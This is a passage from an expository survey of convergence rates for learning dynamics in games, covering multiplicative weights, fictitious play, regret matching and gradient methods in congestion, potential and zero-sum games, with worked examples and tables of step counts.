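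Even when the mixtures move chaotically, their average over time still converges exactly to the equilibrium. At each step, multiplicative weights changes the logarithm of the ratio between the two roads' shares by η times their cost difference. The shares stay away from 0 and 1, so this logarithm stays bounded and the cost differences must average to zero over time. Costs are linear in the shares, so the average shares also give a cost difference of zero, which makes them the equilibrium. If payoffs are nonlinear, as in El Farol, this last step fails, and the average mixture need not be an equilibrium.

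Shrinking the step size eventually brings any fixed population back under the limit, though possibly after a very long chaotic period. If demand grows while the step size shrinks, the chaos can last forever. Chotibut and colleagues extend these results to many roads and to finite numbers of players. In the mean-field experiments, Guo and Laurière's tenfold crowd penalty caused similar instability in mirror descent, which is closely related to multiplicative weights.

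Palaiopanos and colleagues also state a theorem in the opposite direction, that a linear variant converges in every congestion game at any learning rate that keeps its multipliers positive. This variant multiplies each probability by 1 minus the learning rate times the action's cost. It is replicator dynamics in different notation, and El Farol is a congestion game with 1 minus the payoff as the cost. In El Farol with 100 opponents and a learning rate of 0.99, which meets the theorem's condition, each step multiplies a small error by −2.9 if all players start from the same mixture. The error therefore grows, so the theorem cannot hold for every congestion game. The linear variant does converge in the two-player examples.

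### When best replies settle quickly

Overshooting requires many players to move at once. It disappears in El Farol if players decide one at a time, each seeing the current head count. Suppose that 101 players all start at home and go to the bar one after another until 50 are there. The next player would then earn 1/2 whether they went or stayed home, and those at the bar earn 1, so no one has a reason to move and the players have reached an equilibrium after 50 best replies.

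In that equilibrium, some players always go and the others never do. The fraction who go still gives a decent approximation to an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same mixture. If everyone goes with probability 50/101, the regret is 0.02, and the same procedure gives 0.002 in the game with 10,000 opponents. Moving one player at a time amounts to a best-response step of length about 1/P, which shrinks faster than the slope grows as P increases.

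One-at-a-time improvement always converges in congestion games, as Palaiopanos and colleagues note. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (2021) reports that the order in which players move hardly matters for convergence in potential games but matters a lot in others. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, prove a more general version for follow the regularized leader, which chooses the mixture with the highest total past payoff minus a penalty for concentration. This rule includes multiplicative weights when the penalty is constant and becomes fictitious play when there is no penalty. The potential never falls when players update in turn, whatever the learning rate, but the proof for simultaneous updates requires a learning rate of at most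 1/S, where S measures how fast the gradient of the potential can change. A player's own update raises the potential by at least the squared length of the move divided by the learning rate. The interaction between simultaneous moves reduces this gain by at most S/2 times the squared length, so at least half of the gain remains when the rate is 1/S or less.

Convergence can also be fast. Babichenko (2013), in *Best-reply dynamics in large binary-choice anonymous games*, considers two-action games in which opponents affect a player's payoff only through how many of them choose each action, and no single opponent has much influence. A best-reply dynamic reaches an approximate equilibrium in at most a constant times n log n steps, where n is the number of players. If each step is one player's move, this is on the order of log n moves per player. From then on, the dynamic spends almost all its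 time at approximate equilibria, and the exceptions become exponentially rare as n grows. *Fast Convergence of Best-Reply Dynamics in Aggregative Games* proves a similar, nearly linear bound for aggregative games, where payoffs depend on a summary of everyone's actions, and shows that the bound is tight.

In some games, a larger population helps even when players best-respond simultaneously. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2011), in *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games*, studied agents who know only their own payoffs. Each agent keeps one action for a whole stage, occasionally tries others, and then switches to whichever earned the most on average. If best-response iteration converges in the underlying game and payoffs have bounded slopes, most agents reach an approximate equilibrium, and the number of stages doesn't grow with the number of agents. El Farol meets neither condition, because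 best responses there alternate forever and its payoff slope has no bound that holds for every number of players.

Kash and colleagues varied the number of agents in a game where randomly paired agents choose an effort from 0 to 19, and each agent's effort has a higher payoff if its partner works harder. Best responses converge within four stages from any start. With two agents, one agent's mistake set off a chain of wrong replies, and play was chaotic. With 100 agents, all of them quickly came close to the equilibrium, and results were similar with up to 5,000. Random errors average out with more agents, so each agent estimates the payoffs of its actions more reliably. In El Farol, the same averaging makes expected payoffs steeper near the threshold, but here it only removes noise because payoffs vary smoothly.

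Kash and colleagues also built a game in which the averaging does harm. Action 0 always pays 1. Action 1 pays 10 if all the other agents choose the same action as each other, and 0 otherwise. Exact best responses go from an even split to everyone on 0 and then to everyone on 1, which is an equilibrium. But learning agents have to experiment, and in the simulations an agent that had settled on one action still tried the other about 2.5% of the time. So when everyone has settled on 0, action 1 pays on average about 8 with 10 agents, 0.8 with 100 and almost nothing with 1,000. The 10 agents reached the equilibrium. With 100, most agents stayed on action 0 while a small fraction switched to action 1 in alternating stages. With 1,000, the agents stayed on action 0.

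## How averaging over all past play slows progress in common-interest games

Fictitious play takes the short steps that El Farol needs, because its step length falls as 1/t in every game. These shrinking steps slow progress when a run starts far from an equilibrium and has to change direction several times to reach it. This is clearest in common-interest games, where all players receive the same payoff. Players in these games have no reason to avoid each other, and a best reply by one player at a time can only raise everyone's payoff.

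### Old play outweighs new play

After N steps, fictitious play averages over N past choices. If a new action then becomes the best response and remains so, its share of the average takes N steps from that point to reach one half, and 9N steps from that point to reach nine tenths. The time needed to shift the average is therefore proportional to the number of steps already played. If the best response changes again each time the newest action reaches one half, the run doubles in length with every change, and after twenty changes it is about a million times its original length.

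In two-player games, the same delay appears in the running totals of payoffs. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture, so the best response to the opponent's average play is the action that would have earned the most in total over all past rounds. Researchers in online learning call this rule "follow the leader". If one action earns 1 more than another in each of 1,000 rounds and the payoffs then reverse, the first action's total stays ahead for another 1,000 rounds.

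### A spiral of better and better cells

Panageas and colleagues turned this delay into a proof in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell. With six actions each, the payoffs are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
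| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The construction is recursive. The outer ring contains the payoffs 1 to 4, and the 4 × 4 block inside it has the same pattern with 4 added to every positive payoff. Larger games have more rings.

Play starts at row 6, column 1, where the payoff is 1. The row player does better by switching to row 1, where the payoff is 2. The column player then does better by switching to column 6, where it is 3, and the row player by switching to row 5, where it is 4. The path continues to spiral inward to the cell with payoff 11, which is the only equilibrium. At every earlier cell on the path, exactly one player can gain by switching, and the gain is exactly 1. Best-response iteration reaches the equilibrium in ten steps.

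Fictitious play visits the same cells in the same order, but stays longer at each one. Take the cell that pays 5, in row 5 and column 2. Row 2 would pay 6, so it gains 1 per round on row 5. But row 5 earned 4 in every round that the column player spent in column 6, while row 2 earned nothing, and row 2 has to make up that whole difference first. If T(k) is the number of rounds spent at the cell that pays k, the same reasoning gives, for k of 3 or more,

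T(k) = (k − 1) · (T(k − 1) + T(k − 2))

plus at most one round, depending on how ties are broken. The factorials satisfy this recurrence exactly, so T(k) grows about as fast as k!. If ties go to the lower-numbered action, the counts are:

| Payoff of the cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds spent there | 1 | 2 | 7 | 27 | 136 | 816 | 5,713 | 45,703 | 411,328 | 4,113,280 |

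Fictitious play first reaches the best cell in round 4,577,014. The first six counts match an experiment on the 4 × 4 version, in which players switched actions in rounds 2, 4, 11, 38, 174 and 990. How the players break ties hardly matters, since they always take between 2.5 and 4.8 million rounds to reach the best cell of the 6 × 6 game.

For A actions per player, Panageas and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is at least of the order of

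4^A · ((A/2 − 2)!)^4

which is about 1.4 billion for A = 10, up to a constant factor. The bound is very loose, since the recurrence gives nearly 8 × 10^15 rounds for that game. The proof assumes a start in the bottom left corner. If the players choose their first actions at random, they start there with probability 1/A², so the expected number of rounds is lower by at most that factor.

Monderer and Shapley (1996) proved in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests* that fictitious play converges to equilibrium in every such game. The slow progress described here doesn't contradict their theorem, which doesn't cover how long convergence takes. Once the players reach the best cell of the spiral, the remaining error falls as 1/t, but by then t is already in the millions.

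How much the delay matters depends on how much regret an analyst tolerates. While the players are at the cell that pays 10, the regret of their average play stays between about 0.1 and 0.3, in a game with payoffs from 0 to 11. An analyst who accepts a regret of 5% of the payoff range would stop long before this point, while one who requires 0.1% would reject every mixture for millions of rounds. In larger spirals, the payoff range is wider but each move still gains only 1, so the run takes longer and the relative regret is smaller.

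### A symmetric version

The spiral game is not symmetric, because the two players have different payoff tables and start on different actions. But the same delay can occur in a symmetric game in which all players share one mixture. Suppose two players choose among actions 1 to A. Both receive 2a − 1 if they both pick a, 2a if one picks a and the other a + 1, and 0 otherwise. Under any shared mixture, the lowest-numbered action with positive probability has a lower expected payoff than the next action up, unless it is action A. The only symmetric equilibrium is therefore both players picking action A.

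Everyone starts on action 1, with a starting weight of 1. Against action a, the next action pays 1 more than a, but its total payoff starts at zero, while a has already earned 2(a − 1) for every count of action a − 1. Fictitious play therefore moves on from a only when the count of a reaches 2(a − 1) times that of a − 1, plus one if ties go to the older action. The counts are then 1, 3, 13, 79, 633, 6,331 and so on. With ten actions, action 10 first becomes the best response after about 18 million steps. Best-response iteration gets there in 9 steps. Projected gradient ascent with step size 1 takes 18, because it moves half of the probability to the next action in one step and the rest in the following step.

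Starting on action 1 is the worst case. From the uniform mixture, action A − 1 has the highest payoff and the run gets near the top quickly. Analysts who start from many evenly spread mixtures, as Wiedenbeck and Brinkman do, would therefore be unlikely to have every run held up by this kind of delay.

### Older bounds and continuous time

Before the spiral, Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2013) had already given exponentially slow examples for several classes of games in *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play*. One is a common-interest game with two rows and three columns. The payoffs are 1, 2 and 0 in row 1, and 0, 2 + δ and 3 in row 2, where δ is tiny. Play starts at row 1, column 1, and the column player moves to column 2 in the second round. After the first round, row 1 leads row 2 by 1 in total payoff, and each later round reduces that lead by only δ. The players therefore stay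 at row 1, column 2 for about 1/δ rounds, although the only equilibrium is row 2, column 3. With δ = 2^(−k), this takes about 2^k rounds, while writing down the game takes only about k binary digits.

This example is less troubling than the spiral. Brandt and colleagues count the rounds until a player first uses an equilibrium action. Before then, the row player can't gain by changing strategy against the column player's average play, and the column player's regret falls as 1/t, so the average would pass a regret filter early on. The spiral doesn't need tiny payoff differences, and its regret falls much more slowly.

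The delay seems to vanish in continuous time largely because time is measured in different units. Swenson and Kar (2017), in *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, show that continuous-time fictitious play converges exponentially fast in almost every potential game and from almost every start. If the mixture moves towards the best response at a constant rate instead of at a rate of 1/t, one unit of time corresponds to multiplying the number of steps by e, about 2.7. The 4.6 million rounds of the 6 × 6 spiral then last only about 15 units. Exponential convergence in continuous time therefore corresponds to convergence at a power of 1/t in the number of steps.

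### Many players with two actions each

Adding players can lengthen the path much more than adding actions. In Anagnostides and colleagues' example, each of P players has two actions, so there are 2^P joint choices. These are the corners of a P-dimensional cube, and each edge connects two choices that differ in one player's action. The example uses a path along the edges called a snake, in which no corner is next to an earlier one except the corner just before it. With three players, one snake visits the corners 000, 001, 011, 111 and 110.

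All players receive k at the k-th corner of the snake and 0 at every corner off it. From each corner before the last, exactly one player can gain, and only by moving to the next corner, so fictitious play must follow the whole path. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it spends at least (k − 1)! rounds at corner k. With P players, snakes can have a length proportional to 2^P, so the number of rounds is at least the factorial of a constant times 2^P, which is doubly exponential in P. With seven players, the longest snake has 51 corners, and fictitious play needs at least 49!, or about 6 × 10^62, rounds at the second-to-last corner alone.

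Two features of the example limit what it implies for large symmetric games. First, payoffs grow with the length of the snake, so if they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each move gains only about 1/2^P, and the bound applies to tolerances of that size. Second, the players need separate mixtures to follow the path. A symmetric game with two actions and one shared mixture has only one probability to find, however many players there are, and fictitious play moves straight towards an equilibrium.

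### Why smoothing does not remove the delay

Follow the regularized leader responds to the same running totals as fictitious play, but a penalty for concentration makes it spread probability over several actions. Anagnostides and colleagues show that this smoothing doesn't prevent long delays. In two-player common-interest games with A actions each, the rule can take a number of rounds exponential in A · log A to bring regret below one over a polynomial in A. This holds for every penalty that treats all actions alike, including the one that produces multiplicative weights, whether the step size is constant or shrinks like 1/t^α with α below 1.

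On the original spiral matrix, players who start from uniform play reach the best cell within a constant number of rounds. The modified game therefore has an extra row and column with large negative payoffs, which push the players into the first cell of the spiral. From there, smoothing does not let them skip ahead. At round t, a player takes about t^α rounds to move from one action to the next, but the other player takes a number of rounds proportional to t to react, so each move finishes before the next begins.

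The rule can also nearly stop at a mixture far from an equilibrium. Suppose that action 1 has payoff 1 and action 2 has payoff 0 for 1,000 rounds. With step size 0.1, multiplicative weights then gives action 2 a probability of about 4 × 10^(−44). If the payoffs now reverse, the next update multiplies this probability by only about 1.1, and the two actions become equally likely only after another 1,000 rounds. Anagnostides and colleagues call such points spurious fixed points, though the rule can't stay at one forever. They prove that if the mixtures of follow the regularized leader converge to a point, that point is an equilibrium.

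Projected gradient ascent avoids the problem by discarding part of the history at each step. With a squared penalty, follow the regularized leader multiplies the total payoff of each action by η and projects the result onto the simplex. Projected gradient ascent instead adds η times the latest payoffs to the current mixture and projects the sum. In the example, follow the regularized leader has a stored score of 100 for action 1 after 1,000 rounds and needs another 1,000 rounds to cancel it. Projected gradient ascent stores only the mixture (1, 0), because each projection has discarded everything above 1. After the reversal, it moves to (0.95, 0.05) in one step and reaches an even split in ten.

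This is also why projected gradient ascent needs only polynomially many steps. As with follow the regularized leader, a small enough step size ensures that long steps raise the potential by a lot. The potential is bounded, so the rule can take only a limited number of them. A short step means that no player has much to gain, because a large payoff difference would have moved the mixture further. Regret therefore falls below ε within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². The argument fails for follow the regularized leader because it can take tiny steps while players still have a lot to gain.

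Under multiplicative weights with a constant step size, the current probabilities depend on past play, since an action that has done badly for a long time has a tiny probability and has to grow back from it. This is true even though the rule can be written without a running total, by multiplying the current probabilities. Replicator dynamics works in the same way. The table compares the rules in the symmetric game above, with at least five actions. Multiplicative weights and replicator dynamics start with a probability of one in a million on every action except action 1.

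| Rule | Steps on action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, starting weight 1 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 79 |
| Multiplicative weights, step size 0.1 | 138 | 276 | 1,105 | 6,631 |
| Replicator dynamics, payoffs raised by 1 | 34 | 168 | 1,750 | 28,900 |
| Projected gradient ascent, step size 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The figures for multiplicative weights and replicator dynamics are approximate and assume exact arithmetic. With six actions, the probability of action 6 under multiplicative weights falls to about 10^(−2304) by the time the players reach action 5. A program that stores probabilities as standard floating-point numbers rounds this to zero, and the players stay on action 5 with a regret of 1.

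Replicator dynamics keeps its advantage over fictitious play near a mixed equilibrium, but has no general advantage in reaching one. In the worst case, it must change direction as many times as fictitious play, and each change takes longer than the last.

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the delay for rules that keep a full history. In their setting, players take turns and update only when this raises their payoff by at least ε. The potential limits the number of updates to at most a multiple of 1/ε. Between two updates, the total number of rounds grows by at most a factor of 1 + K/ε, where K depends on the game. Multiplying these factors gives a bound exponential in 1/ε², apart from logarithms. The result covers every rule whose cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, including multiplicative weights with a suitably shrinking step size.

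### Regret matching and its truncated form

Regret matching, the one-move version of counterfactual regret minimization, plays each action with probability proportional to its positive cumulative regret. Regret matching+, a variant that poker programs use, resets negative totals to zero after every round. In *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) prove that this change makes an exponential difference to convergence speed in potential games.

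Plain regret matching progresses slowly in a version of the spiral. While the players are in the early cells, the actions they will need later yield zero payoff and accumulate increasingly negative regret. An action with a cumulative regret of −R that outperforms the current mixture by 1 per round still needs R rounds before it gets any probability. With A actions, the rule can therefore take a number of rounds exponential in A · log A to bring regret down to 1/(2A).

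In the same games, each player's cumulative regret per round quickly approaches zero. The players' joint play over time therefore approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The mixtures the players use in a given round can still be far from a Nash equilibrium, so low cumulative regret does not guarantee that those mixtures have low regret.

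Regret matching+ starts moving towards a better action immediately, but its speed depends on the size of its totals. When one player updates and the others keep their strategies fixed, the payoff rises by at least r²/S, where r is the player's regret and S is the sum of the totals. In a potential game these rises can't add up to more than the range of the potential. S grows no faster than √t, so while regret stays at or above ε, the rises over T rounds add up to at least about ε² · √T. Regret therefore falls below ε within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁴. If S grew in proportion to t, the sum would be only about ε² · log T, and the same argument would give an exponential bound.

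The 1/ε⁴ bound also covers symmetric potential games in which all players share a mixture and update together. For players who take turns, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues improve the bound to 1/ε² by shrinking all totals by a fixed percentage each round, so the totals stay bounded.

*Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that this extra discounting is unnecessary. Each update lengthens the vector of totals by at most √(A − 1) times the payoff gained from the change in mixture. When players take turns in a potential game, these payoff gains add up to at most the range of the potential, so the totals stay bounded however long the run is. If players update only when they have enough to gain, regret then falls below ε within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². If they update every time, the rate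 is the same, but the constant depends on the run.

For one shared mixture with simultaneous updates, their rate is also 1/ε², with no step size to choose. The bound's constant grows with the square of the payoff slope. In El Farol this square is proportional to the number of players, so a hundred times as many players raise the bound on the number of steps about a hundredfold.

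## Convergence rates in symmetric zero-sum games as actions are added

Fictitious play can be extremely slow when the players' interests coincide. Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges in two-player zero-sum games, but the rate guaranteed by the proof gets slower with each added action. Since 2025, mathematicians have built games in which fictitious play does slow down as the number of actions grows.

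### One path for both players

Let M(a, b) be the payoff to a player who picks action a against an opponent who picks b. The opponent receives −M(a, b) if the game is zero-sum and M(b, a) if it is symmetric. The game is both if M is skew-symmetric, meaning M(b, a) = −M(a, b) for every pair of actions. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. Every action in such a game earns zero against itself, because M(a, a) = −M(a, a).

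If both players use the mixture σ, their average payoff is zero, so the regret of σ is simply the highest deviation payoff. Work on zero-sum games usually measures error by the duality gap, which is the sum of the two players' regrets. For a shared mixture,

gap = 2 · max over a of u(a)

An action's score is its total payoff against the opponent's past choices. If both players start with the same action and break ties the same way, their scores stay identical and they make the same choice at every step. The gap after t steps is then twice the highest score divided by t.

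Playing an action leaves its own score unchanged, because it earns zero against itself. The highest score therefore never falls, and it can rise only when play switches to another action. In rock-paper-scissors, with ties going to the action listed first, the run begins like this:

| Action played | Steps in a row | Total steps | Scores (rock, paper, scissors) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, −1 | 2.00 |
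| Paper | 3 | 4 | −3, 1, 2 | 1.00 |
| Scissors | 5 | 9 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.44 |
| Rock | 7 | 16 | 2, 3, −5 | 0.38 |
| Paper | 9 | 25 | −7, 3, 4 | 0.32 |
| Scissors | 11 | 36 | 4, −8, 4 | 0.22 |

After m rows, the players have taken m² steps and the highest score is about 2m/3. The gap after t steps is therefore about 4/(3√t), and it falls to 0.01 after about 18,000 steps.

The convergence rate depends on how ties are broken. If each tie goes to the action that has just drawn level, play soon switches every three steps, the highest score stays at 1, and the gap is 2/t. In continuous time, play switches as soon as another action catches up, however ties are broken, so the highest score stays constant and the gap falls as 1/t. Christopher Harris proved this rate for all zero-sum games in 1998. Discrete steps overshoot the moment when the actions draw level, and the extra score gained at each switch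 explains the slower rate.

### Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's proof is an induction that removes one row or column of the payoff table at a time. In 1958, Harold Shapiro used it to show that in a game with m actions for one player and n for the other, the gap falls at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), up to a constant that depends on the game. When both players have A actions, this bound is t^(−1/(2A−2)), which is t^(−1/4) for three actions and t^(−1/38) for twenty.

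Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at rate t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, regardless of the number of actions. This was plausible because many online learning rules achieve that rate. The first counterexample was found 55 years later and relied on ties between actions.

Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, studied a game in which one player wins 1 from the other when their actions match and nothing otherwise. The game is not symmetric, because one player wants to match and the other does not. With A actions, the gap after t rounds can fall as slowly as t^(−1/A) if an adversary may break every tie. With three actions, the first player repeats action 3 while the second evens out its counts on actions 1 and 2. Both then follow a slow two-action run on actions 1 and 2 until the first player's counts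 are level again, and the pattern restarts on a larger scale. With more actions, each run contains the one for a game with one fewer action in the same way.

This left open a weaker form of the conjecture, in which players break ties by a fixed rule. Daskalakis and Pan simulated their own games with random tie-breaking, as well as games with random payoffs, and the results pointed to t^(−1/2). Proofs followed for two families:

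- Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, covered games that pay only when the players match, including the one Daskalakis and Pan used. If ties always go to the action listed first, the rate is t^(−1/2).
- Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, covered rock-paper-scissors with any number of actions arranged in a ring, where each action beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and draws with the rest. If both players start alike, the rate is t^(−1/2) under any tie-breaking rule.

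The second proof generalises the pattern in the table. Play moves around the ring in a fixed order, and each switch raises the highest score by at most the largest payoff, so after m switches the highest score is at most of order m. The gap between the highest score and the score of the next action in the ring is proportional to the highest score, so the time between switches is too. If the highest score rises at every switch, m switches take on the order of m² steps. The proof also covers switches that leave the highest score unchanged. Adding actions to the ring changes the constants but not the exponent.

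### Slower games without ties

Wang (2025) disproved the weaker form too, in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, with a symmetric ten-action game in which the gap falls only as t^(−1/3). Ties occur only at the first step, when all scores are zero. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Players use the tenth action once, at the start, which sets the initial scores.

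Small payoffs link the three copies. While play stays in the first copy, these payoffs raise the scores of the second and lower those of the third. The second copy eventually overtakes the first, then the third overtakes the second, and so on. During turn k, the copy in play repeats the ordinary rock-paper-scissors run from about step 36k² to step 144k², and the next copy starts from about step 36(k + 1)². Play therefore keeps returning to an earlier part of the run, where switches are more frequent and the highest score rises faster.

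If a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, Wang's formulas give a gap of 0.01 after roughly 110,000 steps and 0.001 after about 54 million. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors takes about 18,000 and 1.8 million steps to reach the same gaps. The exponent's effect is modest at loose tolerances but becomes large as the tolerance tightens.

*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) applies this idea repeatedly to ever larger games. For every integer k ≥ 2, it constructs a symmetric zero-sum game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions in which the gap falls as t^(−1/k). Both players open with a prescribed action, and every later best response is unique. Consequently, no single exponent c > 0 guarantees a rate of t^(−c) in all games. The construction came out of exchanges with ChatGPT and Gemini. Abernethy and colleagues checked and simplified it, and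 verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

The first enlargement starts from the ordinary rock-paper-scissors run, which can be divided into phases in which each action has one turn. Phase q takes about 9q steps and raises the highest score by 1. Round q of the enlarged game consists of phases q to 2q − 1 of the small game, which together take on the order of q² steps and raise the highest score by q. Extra actions then return the differences between the three scores to their values at the start of phase q + 1, with all three scores at a higher level, so the next round begins with phase q + 1 instead of phase 2q. After Q rounds, the highest score is of order Q² and the number of steps t is of order Q³, so the gap is of order 1/Q, or t^(−1/3).

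The payoff table is fixed in advance, so it must make each extra action a best response at the right moment. One extra action marks the end of the round. Its score tracks that of a rock-paper-scissors action, minus a correction for the remaining phases, so it trails the leader until the last phase ends and then moves just ahead. Players choose it once, which gives the first reset action the highest score. Playing half of the reset actions lowers the scores of all the older actions, so players don't choose those during the reset. Playing the other half then raises those scores to the pattern that the next round needs.

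Each further enlargement uses the previous game as the small game. Slowing the convergence rate from t^(−1/k) to t^(−1/(k+1)) takes 2k + 3 new actions: the end marker and two groups of k + 1 reset actions. The table compares these games with the guarantee from Robinson's proof. Its step counts are for a gap of 0.01 and ignore constants.

| Actions per player | Rate in the 2026 games | Steps | Guaranteed rate | Steps |
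|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | t^(−1/2) | 10^4 | t^(−1/6) | 10^12 |
| 11 | t^(−1/3) | 10^6 | t^(−1/20) | 10^40 |
| 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10^8 | t^(−1/38) | 10^76 |

The gap between the two rates is still unresolved. Abernethy and colleagues ask whether any family of games comes close to the guaranteed rate without adversarial ties, and which features of a game ensure t^(−1/2). Their result does not use the fewest possible actions, since they also found a seven-action game with a rate of t^(−1/3).

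The constants in these rates matter a great deal. In the 11-action game, the opening action's payoffs reach about 3 million, while no other payoff exceeds 7.5. With all payoffs rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the gap is close to 2/t at first and drops below 0.01 after about 200 steps. The t^(−1/3) rate begins only after roughly 10^16 steps, when the gap is already around 10^(−16). In the 20-action game, the rescaled gap eventually follows about 1.7 × 10^(−56) · t^(−1/4), and the first full round alone takes about 10^67 steps. Abernethy and colleagues chose their payoffs to make the proof simple and do not claim that such extreme values are necessary. These games refute the conjecture but cause no trouble at any tolerance an analyst would use, so Wang's game is the better warning for practice.

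### An average that never settles

Robinson proved that the players' averages approach the set of equilibrium strategies. If the set contains more than one point, the average may keep moving within it. Moon (2026) proves in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that under certain conditions the average must keep moving, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

In one example, player 1 chooses between two rows and player 2 chooses among three columns. Player 2 pays 1 if both choose their first option or both choose their second, 0 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1/4 if player 2 chooses the third column. If player 1 picks the first row with a probability p between 1/4 and 3/4, the third column minimizes player 2's expected payment, so every such p is an equilibrium strategy.

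While p is strictly inside this range, player 2 keeps choosing the third column, which adds the same amount to the scores of both rows. The leading row therefore stays in the lead, and player 1 keeps choosing it until p leaves the range and player 2 switches to a column that favours the other row. Then p swings back. Because p is an average over all steps so far, moving it from 1/4 to 3/4 takes twice as many steps as have already been played, so the swings take increasingly long but never get smaller.

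The theorem has four conditions:

- Neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that some other strategy beats against every choice of the opponent.
- Player 1's equilibrium strategies fill a region with positive length, area or volume, depending on the number of actions.
- All of these strategies use every action.
- Player 1's average starts outside the region, which includes the usual case of starting with no history.

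These conditions force player 2 to have a single equilibrium strategy. In a skew-symmetric game both players have the same set of equilibrium strategies, so player 1's set cannot be a whole region, as the theorem requires. The theorem therefore does not apply to the symmetric games above, and Moon leaves open exactly which games behave this way. Where it does apply, the duality gap still goes to zero, so a filter on regret would accept the result even though the mixture never stops moving.

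### Gradient rules in the same games

A learning rule that uses the size of payoff differences does not necessarily converge faster than fictitious play in these games. Lazarsfeld and colleagues analysed follow the regularized leader with a squared penalty, which they call gradient descent. If one action's score leads all others by more than 1/η, where η is the step size, the rule puts all the probability on that action, as fictitious play would. In ring-shaped rock-paper-scissors games, the scores spread out over time, so with a large constant η the rule plays a single action most of the time and switches between actions in the same order as fictitious play.

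From almost every shared starting mixture, the average of play has a gap of order t^(−1/2) if the constant step size η exceeds a threshold that depends on the payoffs and the starting mixture. Lazarsfeld and colleagues could not prove the same for smaller constant step sizes. Their guarantee for a step size of order 1/√T, where T is the planned number of steps, is no better than for large constant steps, which gave lower cumulative regret in their simulations.

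Projected gradient steps by two players who update simultaneously also give an average gap of order 1/√T. Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, prove a faster rate when the players take turns, so that the second player's step uses the first player's newest mixture. With step size η, the gap of the averages is then at most 15/(2ηT) in every two-player zero-sum game and from any starting point. They also checked the proof in Lean. The step size must stay below a limit that depends on the smallest probability of any action used in a suitable equilibrium and on how much less the unused actions earn. In rock-paper-scissors the limit is about 0.068, which guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 within about 11,000 steps. If an equilibrium spreads probability over more actions, the smallest probability shrinks and the guarantee weakens.

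Alternating updates require two players, so they cannot be applied to a single shared mixture, but an analyst can simulate two separate players. In a skew-symmetric game, the duality gap of the two players' average strategies is the sum of the regrets that each average would have as a shared mixture. If the gap is small, either average is therefore a good approximate symmetric equilibrium.

Multiplicative weights, called Hedge in online learning, depends much less on the number of actions. With a suitable step size, its average gap is of order √(log A / T). Optimistic multiplicative weights counts the latest payoffs twice, as a forecast of the next ones, which reduces the gap to order log A / T. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (Tsuchiya, 2025) restates a bound of (4 log A + 1)/T on the gap of the averages for payoffs between −1 and 1. This bound guarantees a gap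 of at most 0.01 within about 1,300 steps for 20 actions and 2,900 for 1,000. Tsuchiya shows that for large T the leading constant cannot be improved for this rule and step size. The rule also suits symmetric games, because two players who start from uniform mixtures with the same step size always have the same mixture. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) applies the same kind of forecast to fictitious play.

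These rates all describe averages, whereas Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's procedure tests the last mixture of each run, which may not converge in a zero-sum game. Nan and colleagues give a game with two actions per player in which the last mixtures of the alternating rule keep a gap above a fixed level, whatever the step size. The last mixtures of optimistic multiplicative weights do converge if the equilibrium is unique, but *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow. An analyst who runs gradient rules on a zero-sum game should therefore also compute the running average and test its regret.

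## Games in which the updates cycle for ever

In two-player zero-sum games, fictitious play can be very slow, but its average always approaches the set of equilibria. In some other games the average cycles for ever, although game theorists once conjectured that it would approach equilibrium in every game. Each lap of the cycle takes longer than the last.

### Shapley's chase and Jordan's three coins

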